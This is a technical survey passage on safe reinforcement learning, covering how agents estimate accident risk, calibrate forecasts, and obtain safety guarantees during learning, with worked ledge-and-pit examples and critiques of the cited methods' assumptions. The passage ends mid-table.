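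In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs to bound the chance that the current policy violates its constraints. They turn these bounds into two safe regions of the state space, one stricter than the other. They then use a generative network to produce training scenarios from the states in only one of the regions, where the evidence is weakest. They report that this tightens the bounds far more than random disturbances or random actions do. The bounds assume that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment.

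### Borrowing evidence from other states

With thousands of states, an agent can't test each one separately, so it has to use data from some states to estimate the hazard of others. The simplest way is to assume similar states have similar hazards. If 100 squares are alike, 60 clean visits to each give 6,000 visits, enough to certify an average hazard of 0.0005. But if 99 of the squares are harmless and one has a hazard of 0.05, the average is still 0.0005, so the pooled bound holds even though the hazard of one square is 100 times the limit.

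The assumption that nearby states have similar hazards is least reliable at the edge of danger, where errors matter most. The last flat square and the first ledge square are neighbours, but their hazards are 0 and 0.01. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to an earlier method that judges a state's safety by the states near it.

An agent can also use the dynamics to share information between states. A state's tail risk depends on that of the next state, so the learner can use one accident to update its risk estimates for every state that leads to it. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses this relation to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of future failure after each action. The paper leaves open how to handle states unlike those in the training data, where the network may output a low risk that the data don't support.

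*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the tail risk of the current policy. The method has a bound on the probability of failure that holds throughout training. Its experiments still produced failures when the permitted risk was zero, mainly because the network was inaccurate early in training.

### How many steps until an accident?

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, train a "steps-to-cost" network that outputs a probability for each possible number of steps until the agent enters an unsafe state. The last entry is the probability of staying safe throughout a fixed horizon. Unlike a single probability, this distribution distinguishes danger one step away from danger twenty steps away.

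For a robot about to cross the ten-square ledge, the correct entries are 0.0100 for a fall on the first ledge step, 0.0099 on the second, and so on down to 0.0091 on the tenth, which leaves 0.904 for staying safe. The ten fall probabilities add up to the tail risk. The same output also gives the hazard at each step, which is that step's entry divided by the probability of having survived until then. Here the hazard is always 0.01.

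The training data come from stored runs. If a run ends in an accident, each state in it is labelled with the number of steps that remained before the accident. Otherwise, every state in the run is labelled safe for the whole horizon. This makes the hazard estimates too low for states near the end of a run. If time runs out when the robot is two steps onto the ledge, the first ledge square is labelled safe for the full horizon, although the robot observed only two steps.

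The stored runs also come from many past policies. Suppose half of them cross the ledge and half turn back at the last flat square. The network then learns a risk of 0.048 for that square, the average of 0.096 for crossing and zero for turning back. This is an estimate of tail risk within the horizon under a mixture of past policies, so a designer could not compare it with a limit on the current policy's risk.

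Mani and colleagues add the output of the steps-to-cost network to the agent's state and let the agent learn how to use it. On a small island grid, an agent without any safety information had so many early accidents that it assigned low values to every square and shuttled between a few squares near the start. An agent that was given the distance to the nearest water explored more and learned to reach the goal. The steps-to-cost network has to supply this kind of information in tasks where nobody provides it.

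The table shows what happened when they added the network to CPO, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with steps-to-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal navigation | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
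| | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |

The gain in PointGoal is mostly in reward, since the cost rate fell by only 7%. The paper reports a fall of almost 20%, but that figure fits only the part of the rate above 1.

Training the network on runs from a mix of policies improved CPO more than training it only on the current policy's runs. A single number for the current policy's risk did not improve CPO at all, because CPO already estimates expected cost. The main weakness is the limited horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An accident is certain from the start of the track but many steps away, so the network rates that starting state as safe.

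### Which actions come before accidents?

An accident proves that the actions before it were dangerous on that occasion, but no finite record proves that an action never leads to one. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, therefore avoid labelling anything as safe. They train a classifier $F(s,a)$ to distinguish state-action pairs in runs that end in an accident from pairs drawn from all runs, and then convert its output into a risk:

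$$\Pr(\text{accident}\mid s,a)=\frac{F(s,a)}{1-F(s,a)}.$$

Suppose an action on the ledge occurs 100 times in the whole record, including 10 times in runs that end in a fall. An ideal classifier outputs $10/(10+100)=1/11$, and the formula converts this to $10/100=0.1$.

The conversion works only if the classifier is trained on the two groups in their true proportions. Suppose the record contains 10,000 pairs, of which 500 belong to accident runs. If training uses equal-sized samples from each group, the action makes up 2% of the accident sample and 1% of the other. The ratio is then 2, which the method caps at 1, so a 10% risk is estimated as a certainty. Zhang and Guo do not specify the proportions.

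It is also unclear which risk the classifier learns. It is defined to estimate tail risk under the policies that generated the data, but the algorithm as listed stores only the last pair before each accident as a dangerous example. A classifier trained on those pairs estimates something closer to the next-step hazard.

The agent multiplies the predicted risk by a penalty weight, subtracts the result from its reward, and ends a training run early if the risk exceeds 0.9. To choose the weight, Zhang and Guo assume that in a run leading to an accident, the risk rises linearly from its starting value to 1. If the risk starts at 0 and the accident happens after 100 steps, the risk would pass 0.9 at step 90. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula then requires a weight of at least 18 times the gap between the highest and lowest reward.

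Stopping early when the predicted risk reaches 0.9 suits a walking robot that gradually loses its balance. On the ledge, however, the risk of slipping during the rest of the crossing falls from 0.096 to 0.01 as the robot advances, so a robot that slips on the last square does so when its risk is lowest. A correct prediction would never get near 0.9, and the early stop would never trigger.

The experiments used four simulated robots, with falls counted as accidents and three training runs for each robot. The method earned high returns with few violations and clearly outperformed two other methods that do not model the dynamics. Compared with a method that does model them, it did slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah, where it needed more examples of accidents at the start, and better on Hopper and Humanoid. Zhang and Guo did not test whether the predicted probabilities matched accident rates.

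### How sure is the agent of its estimate?

An estimated hazard of 0.01 means more after 10,000 visits than after ten. The Bayesian method in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* keeps track of this difference. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count $\alpha_j$ for every possible next state $j$, beginning with a prior count and adding 1 whenever that outcome occurs. With $\alpha_0$ as the total, its belief about the probability of outcome $j$ has

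$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}.$$

The agent combines these into a mean $\bar\varrho$ and an approximate variance $\bar V$ for the paper's $m$-step risk, a short-horizon tail risk that assumes the agent takes the actions it believes safest after the first. For a confidence level $C$, Cantelli's inequality then gives a cautious upper estimate:

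$$\Phi=\bar\varrho+\sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}.$$

The agent permits actions for which $\Phi$ is within the limit. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest mean risk.

The learner still needs data. For a one-step hazard with a prior count of 1 for an accident and no accidents so far, $\Phi$ is about $5.4/\alpha_0$ at 95% confidence, so certifying a hazard of 0.0005 requires a total count of about 10,700. The exact Bayesian bound would be about $3/\alpha_0$, the same rule as before. Cantelli's inequality requires more data because it holds for a belief of any shape.

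A prior total of 100 replaces only 100 of those visits. The method instead lowers $C$ as the agent revisits a state, until the estimate uses only the mean. This lets the agent explore more, but it deliberately makes the estimate less cautious.

The main test was a slippery bridge on a grid of 400 squares. An action moved the agent in the intended direction 96% of the time, and each of the four other outcomes, including staying put, had a 1% chance. The agent could see unsafe squares up to two steps away and estimated risk over two steps. The figures are averages over ten agents.

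| Initial belief about each wrong move | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| 6.25% | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty for accidents | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

Under the same risk limit of 0.01 per action, agents with the correct belief had accidents in 2.9% of episodes, far more than agents that overestimated the danger. Agents with the correct belief judged that a square next to the unsafe area carried a 1% risk, which the limit allowed, while the pessimistic agents stayed one square further away. Accidents occurred in more than 1% of episodes because the limit applies to each action, and an agent can take many such risks in one episode.

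With an uninformed belief, the agent had accidents more often under the strict limit (28% of episodes) than under the loose one (11%). Near an unsafe square, every action looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action now looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one run, it learned to stand still beside the unsafe square until it slipped.

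Pessimism was not reliable either. With diagonal moves added, agents with the same intermediate prior and a limit of 0.01 crossed only 17.6 times and had 14.5 accidents. The proof that the estimates converge to the true risk assumes that the agent tries every reachable action infinitely often, which a cautious agent avoids doing.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Two people with diabetes may have the same glucose reading but face different risks from the same dose of insulin if only one of them has just eaten. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the near-term risk of each action from recent observations and actions, which cover 24 minutes in the glucose task. The estimate lies between next-step hazard and tail risk, and it depends on the policies used to collect the training data.

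The controller first excludes actions with a predicted risk $\hat\rho$ above 0.25. It scores the rest with several networks that each estimate the action's value, and combines the highest and lowest estimates:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^++\hat\rho\,Q^-.$$

If the estimates range from 6 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.1 scores 9.6 and one with a risk of 0.25 scores 9. The pessimistic estimate never gets a weight above 0.25, because the filter removes riskier actions. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the filter and from a separate penalty on predicted risk during training.

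On ten simulated adult patients over 14 days, the method kept glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% for PPO and 74.4% for a planner that tracks the hidden state. It also ran about nine times faster than the planner. Its time in range was higher because glucose was high less often, but glucose was dangerously low 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for PPO.

### Does a forecast of 5% mean 5%?

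A risk estimate is calibrated if accidents happen about 5% of the time when it forecasts a 5% chance, and likewise at other levels. Calibration matters less when an agent only has to choose between actions. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that uncalibrated forecasts may still work if they rank actions correctly by reward. But a risk limit also requires accurate probabilities, because an agent that estimates every accident probability at half its true value will rank actions correctly by risk and still permit twice the intended risk.

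Liu and colleagues compared their predicted glucose risk with the risk computed afterwards from the glucose level that followed. The average error was 0.0055, and the two agreed on whether the risk exceeded 0.25 in 98.12% of steps. The predicted risk exceeded this threshold in 47.60% of steps and the later risk in 49.27%. It follows that the prediction missed a high risk in about 1.8% of steps and gave a false alarm in only 0.1%, so nearly all the threshold errors underestimated the danger. Because both risks use the same formula, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks the glucose forecast and not whether a risk of 0.25 leads to harm a quarter of the time.

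*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) provides a more direct test by predicting whether a camera-controlled system will still be safe a given number of steps ahead. It scores forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. For a pole balanced on a cart, one predictor scored 0.033 at 20 steps but 0.269 at 200 steps, worse than always forecasting 50%. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to fit observed frequencies, improved the scores to 0.029 and 0.195.

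In the follow-up, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), uncalibrated predictors were typically too confident in whichever outcome they favoured, and recalibration consistently reduced the error. These tests involve frequent outcomes. For a hazard of 0.0005, a calibration error of 0.01 would be twenty times the hazard itself, and checking the calibration would again take thousands of visits.

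### Places that do not stay safe

All these methods lose accuracy if the hazard changes after the agent has measured it. For example, a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole can find a sunny square that is dark a day later. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) gives each state $s$ an unknown safety value $g(t,s)$ that changes over time. The state is safe at time $t$ if this value is at or above a threshold. The agent gets only noisy measurements of the value, and only at its current state.

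Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, predicts the rest with a Gaussian process, a probability model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for an unknown function's value at every point. A kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points correlate. Here the points can differ in both place and time, so the algorithm can predict that a square is probably sunny because the one next to it was sunny an hour ago.

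A simplified case shows why certainty fades. Suppose the rover measures a value of 1 in some square, without noise, and then leaves. Before the measurement, the model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If $k$ is the correlation between the square's values now and $\Delta$ hours ago, the model now has

$$\text{mean}=k,\qquad\text{variance}=1-k^2,\qquad k=e^{-\Delta^2/(2\ell^2)}.$$

The length-scale $\ell$ determines how quickly old measurements lose their relevance. The lunar experiment used 9 hours for one of its time kernels, a safety threshold of −0.25, and a lower bound $\sqrt2$ standard deviations below the mean. With those settings:

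| Hours since the visit | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Still counts as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.49 | yes |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.05 | yes |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.52 | no |

After nine hours, the model still predicts that the square is safe, but the prediction is now too uncertain to allow a visit. If safety did not change over time, the first measurement would be enough permanently.

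A safe square can also trap the agent if it and all the squares around it are about to become unsafe. ST-SafeMDP therefore enters a state only if, from there, it can reach a state that will be safe at the next step. The future safe set is unknown, so the algorithm uses a cautious estimate that assumes a maximum rate at which safety can change over space and time. Among the permitted states, it favours those with high predicted safety and high uncertainty, because measuring them is most likely to enlarge and maintain the safe area.

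Unlike the hazards on the ledge, the model's probabilities reflect what the agent does not yet know. Transitions here are deterministic, so a move either leads to an unsafe state or does not. Each probability concerns the safety of a given state at a given time and does not depend on a policy.

In 100 random grid worlds, ST-SafeMDP had no failures. A version that ignored time failed in 36, and one whose kernel treated space and time as separate influences failed in 25. In the lunar simulation, ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions, the version that ignored time took 17, and the version with the separate kernel took 14. ST-SafeMDP identified only 24% of the safe squares there as safe, but the other two identified even fewer.

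Zero failures in 100 worlds is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, by the $3/n$ rule. The lunar test also favoured the method, because Wachi and colleagues created its 200 time steps by interpolating between five real images, so the light changed gradually, as the model assumes. They exclude cliffs, rocks and hazards that appear suddenly, which rules out the pit.

Their theorem guarantees a safe next state with probability at least $1-\delta$, but only with much wider margins than those used in the experiments. The margin is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, where $\beta_t$ is a scaling factor that was 2 in the experiments. At step 200 with $\delta=0.05$, the theorem's formula would put $\beta_t$ above 170,000 even if the term measuring how much the agent could learn were only 1. The margins would then be roughly 290 times as wide, and the rover might never find a square it could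 enter.

### Moving obstacles and changing conditions

If the agent can observe how a danger moves, it does not need to estimate a probability. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) represents a moving obstacle as a circle with a centre and radius for each time step, and the vehicle must stay outside it. The method uses a barrier function that rises steeply near the circle's edge. With a gap of $x$ metres, a barrier of $-\log x$ has a slope of size $1/x$, so the push away from the obstacle is ten times as strong at 0.1 metres as at 1 metre.

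Learning can become unstable if the barrier is added only to the cost, because the cost may jump between one time step and the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore also build the barrier's push into the policy. The learner evaluates the policy several steps ahead against the constraints that will apply then, since a gap that is open now may close. Zhang and colleagues report better results than several other methods in Safety Gym and successful tests on two real vehicles. The method does not estimate hazard or tail risk, and it needs a model of the vehicle's motion.

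*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses changes that the agent cannot observe directly. It models them as a hidden context, such as the state of the floor in the room, that affects the transition probabilities. If the context changes faster than the agent can adapt, a policy that was safe before can cause safety violations until the agent adapts.

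*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) studies abrupt, large changes, modelled as a CMDP whose dynamics vary over time. It uses soft safety constraints because hard ones would require the agent never to forget any safety-critical behaviour while learning new conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) covers both limits on cumulative cost and constraints on each decision. The distinction matters most just after a change, when violations may cluster.

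A hidden change in the hazard can make old evidence misleading, but by the $3/n$ rule, discarding that evidence raises the lowest hazard an agent can certify. Suppose the robot has visited a square 6,000 times without a fall, and someone then polishes the floor, raising the hazard to 0.01. Over the next 100 visits, it will fall about once. Its average over all 6,100 visits is then about 0.00016, which is still below the limit of 0.0005. Using only the last 100 visits gives the right estimate of about 0.01, but 100 visits could never certify a hazard below 0.03, even on a perfectly safe floor. If conditions change every 1,000 visits and the agent cannot carry evidence over from one period to the next, the lowest hazard it can certify is about 0.003, six times the limit.

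## What can be guaranteed during learning?

An agent that needs thousands of visits to measure a hazard has to act while it is still measuring. Some guarantees cover only the final policy, while others cover every action during training. A robot that falls off a ledge 500 times and then always avoids it meets only the first kind of guarantee. That is enough in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real room needs protection from its first step.

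### Measuring the cost of learning

Regret is the reward an agent loses because it is still learning. Over $K$ episodes it is

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\bigr),$$

where $V^*$ is the best expected reward of any policy that respects the safety limit and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the expected reward of the policy in episode $k$. If the best permitted policy earns 10 per episode, and the agent earns 7 in each of the first 100 episodes and 10 afterwards, its regret rises to 300 and stays there.

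An unsafe policy may earn more than $V^*$, which lowers the regret. A learner therefore also needs a measure of how often and how badly it breaks the limit. Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up the excess cost at every step:

$$C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{c(s_{k,t})-\tau,\,0\},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a state, $\tau$ the limit and $T$ the number of steps in an episode. As in the step-wise measure described earlier, steps below the limit do not offset the excess.

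Many bounds on regret and violation grow with the square root of the amount of experience, so four times as much training doubles the bound. The average regret or violation per episode goes to zero, but the total may keep growing forever.

### Learning from a limited number of violations

Xiong and colleagues study a setting where each state has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, and the agent gets a noisy reading of that cost only when it is in the state. A state is unsafe if its cost exceeds $\tau$. They assume only that some policy starting from the initial state never reaches an unsafe state, not that every state has a safe action.

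Their algorithm, SUCBVI, begins by treating every state as safe. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It marks a state as unsafe once the readings show with enough confidence that its cost exceeds $\tau$.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has led to a marked state at least once.
3. In unmarked states, it picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those that have never led to a marked state.

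In the room, the marks would spread from the pit to every square of the ledge and the margin, because every action there can end in a fall. Like the definitions of Hans and colleagues, this rule ignores how likely the fall is, so the robot ends up staying on flat floor.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N=KT$ steps in total, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$C(K)\lesssim\sqrt{SN},\qquad R(K)\lesssim\sqrt{T^3SAN}.$$

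For a room with 100 squares, four actions and 100 steps per episode, the violation bound is 10,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per step. The regret bound is much weaker. For about the first four million episodes, it exceeds the largest reward the agent could earn. Xiong and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that neither result's dependence on $S$ or $N$ can be improved.

They also prove a violation bound that does not grow with $N$, so violations eventually stop. The bound contains the term $S^2AT^2$, which is 400 million in this room, so it improves on $\sqrt{SN}$ only after about $10^{15}$ steps.

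A bound of 10,000 violations is useful if a violation means driving slightly too fast, but useless if each one destroys a robot. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no initial knowledge of its environment cannot avoid every violation.

Methods that aim for no violations during learning need more prior knowledge. Shi and colleagues (2023) study hard constraints at each step in linear mixture MDPs, where the transition probabilities are an unknown weighted mix of known functions. According to Xiong and colleagues, this method does not require a known safe action in every state, but the agent must know in advance which next states each action can lead to. In the room, the robot would have to know that a step on the ledge can end in the pit, though not how often. The method also assumes that the agent can adjust its actions continuously, as a driver does when turning a wheel,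 so it does not apply to a finite set of separate actions such as the robot's steps.

### A limit that the agent learns on arrival

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require zero violations throughout training under a limit that can change at every step. If $g(s,a)$ is the unknown cost of an action, the agent must satisfy

$$g(s_t,a_t)\le b_t\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

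and it learns the threshold $b_t$ only at step $t$. Such a limit could suit a room with moving obstacles. They call this the generalised safe exploration problem.

They claim it covers three older kinds of constraint: a constant limit per step, a limit on the total cost of every run, and a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. For the limit on total cost, $b_t$ is the remaining budget. The claim about expected visits conflicts with their statement that the problem excludes limits on expected totals, because the number of unsafe visits is a total cost in which each visit costs 1.

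Their method, MASE, gives every action an estimated cost $\mu(s,a)$ and an error margin $\Gamma(s,a)$. It then works as follows:

1. The agent may take an action only if $\mu(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\le b_t$.
2. After acting, it observes the next state and the new threshold, and checks whether any action there passes the test.
3. If none does, an emergency stop returns the agent to its starting state, and the learner penalises the action that led there.

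An action with an estimated cost of 0.3 and a margin of 0.1 passes when the threshold is 0.5 but fails when the threshold drops to 0.35, even if the estimate is exactly right. Early in training, many stops are false alarms of this kind. MASE therefore sets the penalty to a constant $c$ divided by the smallest margin in the new state. With $c=1$, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2 and a margin of 0.01 gives a penalty of 100. As the margins shrink, MASE also updates the penalties in its stored data.

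If all the margins are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability the agent never exceeds a threshold during the whole of training. The guarantee relies on an emergency stop that works from every state. On the ledge, where even pausing carries a hazard of 0.01, somebody would have to lift the robot off before its next step.

The results on reward need more. Wachi and colleagues assume that the best policy always stays at least $\zeta$ below the threshold. Once every margin is at most $\zeta/2$, a large enough penalty makes the best policy for the penalised problem the best policy for the original one. If costs and values depend on $d$ known features in a simple way (a generalised linear model), the regret from episode $k^*$ onwards is at most of order

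$$T\sqrt{d^3(K-k^*)}.$$

This becomes informative roughly $d^3$ episodes after $k^*$, where $d$ is the number of features. That is 1,000 episodes with ten features, and 64 million if each of the room's 400 state-action pairs has its own feature.

The starting point $k^*$ is finite only if the agent's experience varies in every direction of the feature space. This may never happen, because an agent that is not allowed to try dangerous actions cannot learn about features that only those actions have. Xiong and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2021 algorithm, whose exploration phase can last forever in a problem with finitely many states.

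### What the MASE experiments tested

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with five random seeds. The limit was 20 unsafe steps per episode. MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training. CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and a learner without safety constraints broke it repeatedly, and Sauté RL broke it in some episodes. MASE learned faster than Sauté RL, but its final policy earned less reward than those of the other methods.

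These tests required little prediction of danger. A step uses at most 1 unit of budget, so without discounting every action passes the check while at least 1 unit remains. After 20 unsafe steps the threshold is zero, and an action passes only if the model assigns zero probability to its using any budget. A simple rule that counts unsafe steps and ends the run at the twentieth would also have met the limit. The experiment does show that an agent can earn a reasonable reward with such stops in place.

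### A safe policy to fall back on

If nobody can stop the run, the agent needs a policy that is already safe enough. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) use $p$-safety, which means that the probability of reaching a forbidden state before the goal is at most $p$. They assume that every run ends within $T_{\max}$ steps, and that the agent knows an action with a hazard of at most $p/T_{\max}$ in every state close to the forbidden set. By Boole's inequality, a baseline policy built from these actions has an accident probability of at most $p$.

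This is the same uniform rule, but only the baseline has to follow it. With $p=0.1$ and 100 steps, the hazard at each step may be at most 0.001. The margin around the pit just meets this limit, and the ledge exceeds it. The learned policy may concentrate its risk where that helps most.

Mazumdar and colleagues infer the maximum length $T_{\max}$ from the assumption that every run eventually ends, but this does not follow. A run that ends with probability one half at each step eventually ends but has no maximum length, so the bound has to be assumed separately.

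The pSRL algorithm estimates the transition probabilities before each episode and solves a linear program for the best policy. It adds three times the estimated error to every hazard to stay safe, and lowers the cost of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. If the linear program has no solution, the agent uses the baseline policy for that episode.

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that pSRL uses is $p$-safe. This guarantee still allows accidents. If $p=0.05$, it allows an average of up to 50 accidents in 1,000 training episodes.

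The regret is at most of order

$$\frac{S\sqrt{A\,T_{\max}^3\,K}}{p-p_s},$$

where $p_s$ is the accident probability of the baseline. The bound becomes useless as the baseline's risk approaches the limit. It is also slow to become informative otherwise. Even without the factor $1/(p-p_s)$, it takes about a million episodes in the room before it falls below the largest possible regret.

The second algorithm, ER-pSRL, adds an entropy term to the objective, which rewards policies that spread their choices over more actions. Without this term, the objective is linear and the solutions lie at corners of the permitted region, so a small change in the estimates can produce a very different policy. With it, the policy changes smoothly from one episode to the next. Mazumdar and colleagues prove a regret bound for ER-pSRL without the factor $1/(p-p_s)$.

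That bound is doubtful when the limit is barely achievable. Both algorithms follow the baseline until their program has a solution, and according to the paper, the two programs have the same feasible solutions. If the safest policy has a risk only 0.0001 below $p$, the error terms must shrink to about that size before either program has a solution. This takes longer when the gap is smaller, and every episode until then adds regret if the baseline performs badly. A bound that covers all such cases should therefore depend on the gap. The weight on the entropy term also still contains $1/(p-p_s)$.

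In a test with five states and $p=0.5$, both algorithms stayed within the limit, and ER-pSRL had lower and steadier regret. The baseline's risk was only about 0.1, so the test did not cover the case where the two bounds differ most.

### A limit ten times tighter needs a hundred times the visits

The shield in RECREG, which permits an action only if its tail risk under the backup policy is below $\epsilon_t$, needs accurate transition probabilities. When it has to learn them, Goodall and Belardinelli require a number of visits to every state-action pair of order

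$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 S\,\log\frac{AS}{\delta}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps within which the shield can detect danger, and $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk estimate, which must be smaller than $\epsilon_t$. The permitted error is squared because the error of an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a limit ten times tighter takes 100 times as many visits. The horizon is also squared because errors add up over $H$ steps, so each one has to be $H$ times smaller.

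The shield permits an action only if its estimated risk is at most $\epsilon_t-\epsilon'$. Setting $\epsilon'$ close to the limit would block nearly all risky actions, so half the limit is a useful choice. With a limit of 0.0005, a horizon of ten steps and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 1.4 trillion visits to each of the room's 400 state-action pairs, even without its constant factor. At a hazard of 0.01, those visits would include 14 billion falls for each action on each ledge square. The guarantee therefore begins only after the agent has done what the shield is meant to prevent. RECREG is provably safe from the start only when it already knows the transition probabilities.

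The $3/n$ rule needed only about 6,000 accident-free visits for the same limit, because its requirement grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon_t$ instead of its square. Much of the difference comes from the method of proof. The theorem requires the same accuracy for common and rare outcomes, although a learner can estimate rare ones more precisely. Mazumdar and colleagues use this extra precision in their error ranges. For an outcome the agent has never seen, the ranges narrow in inverse proportion to the number of visits rather than to its square root. In experiments on small environments, RECREG met the required safety in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mainly in larger state spaces.

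Limits that fall over time require far more visits. Under the series rule, the limit at the hundredth step is 10,000 times smaller than at the first, so the formula requires 100 million times as many visits. No fixed number of visits is enough for an endless run.

The theorem's confidence also runs out. Each step may fail with probability $\delta_t=2\delta$, and the overall confidence is

$$1-\sum_t\delta_t=1-2\delta n$$

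after $n$ steps. With $\delta=0.05$, this reaches zero after ten steps, and for an endless run it is uninformative however small the fixed $\delta$ is. A single run of 100 steps at 95% confidence needs $\delta=0.00025$. That is affordable, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm and the number of visits rises by only about 60%.

The problem lies in how the failure probabilities are counted, and it looks repairable. If the agent computes risks exactly from one fixed estimated model, every check is correct whenever the model is accurate, so a single failure probability $\delta$ covers the whole run. If the model changes or the agent estimates risks by simulation, the failure probabilities of individual checks can shrink over time so that their sum stays finite.

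### When no action meets the limit

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, criticise methods that assume a known safe action in every state. In their example, a racing driver one metre from a brick wall at 100 kilometres per hour has no safe action left. Their own method, LoBiSaRL, tries to avoid such states by requiring at each step that all remaining actions in the run are safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

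To predict that far ahead, the agent must know a conservative policy that changes the state only slightly at each step, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. The prediction becomes more pessimistic the more another policy differs from this one. LoBiSaRL predicts safety from the features of states and actions, and it also assumes that similar states and actions have similar features. This assumption suits a car approaching a wall better than a robot at the edge of the ledge, where neighbouring squares differ sharply.

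Other methods need a rule for what the agent does when it reaches such a state. MASE stops the run, which may require human help. Where that help is too expensive, Wachi and colleagues suggest teaching the agent to return to the start on its own. The way back may also be dangerous. From the middle of the ten-square ledge, even the safest way back carries a risk of 0.049.

SUCBVI allows the violation and counts it toward the total. In a potentially unsafe state, its algorithm picks the action with the highest estimated reward, whether or not that action is safe. A robot halfway along the ledge would therefore keep going if the far side had a higher estimated reward, even if retreating carried half the risk. This is a poor response to an emergency, although the bound on total violation still holds.

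RECREG's backup policy aims to choose the least unsafe action, which seems more sensible. However, *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that a learner can oscillate forever if it takes the best action that meets the limit, or the least unsafe action when none does.

In one example, an agent can move left towards failure or right towards the goal. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. If the agent gets one square to the right, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to where it was. Each step carries a penalty of 1, which favors moving left because failure ends the run quickly. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.85.

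| First action | Risk if the agent always goes left afterwards | Risk if it always goes right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.59 |

A learner that currently always goes right estimates the risk of going left at 0.82. This meets the limit, and going left has a lower cost, so the learner switches to always going left. The risk of going left is now 0.89, which breaks the limit, so the learner switches back and its estimate returns to 0.82. This cycle repeats however long the learner trains, so every second policy is unsafe.

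This happens because the tail risk of an action depends on what the agent does later. A policy that goes left on the first visit and right on every later visit has a risk of 0.82 and meets the limit. Lee and colleagues rule out this policy because they want a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, so that people can explain its choices. Augmenting the state to record the first visit would allow the policy.

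The remedy is to keep every earlier constraint in force. Once going left has failed the test, it stays forbidden, and the learner settles on going right. But an inaccurate early estimate could then ban a good action permanently. The algorithm therefore builds up the constraints by horizon. It starts with the risk of failure on the next step, which does not depend on later choices, then adds the risk over two steps, three steps and so on. An action has to pass the test at every horizon. The method is deliberately cautious, and it requires a model of the environment.

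### Which limits do the guarantees cover?

| Method | What it limits | How the limit can vary | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
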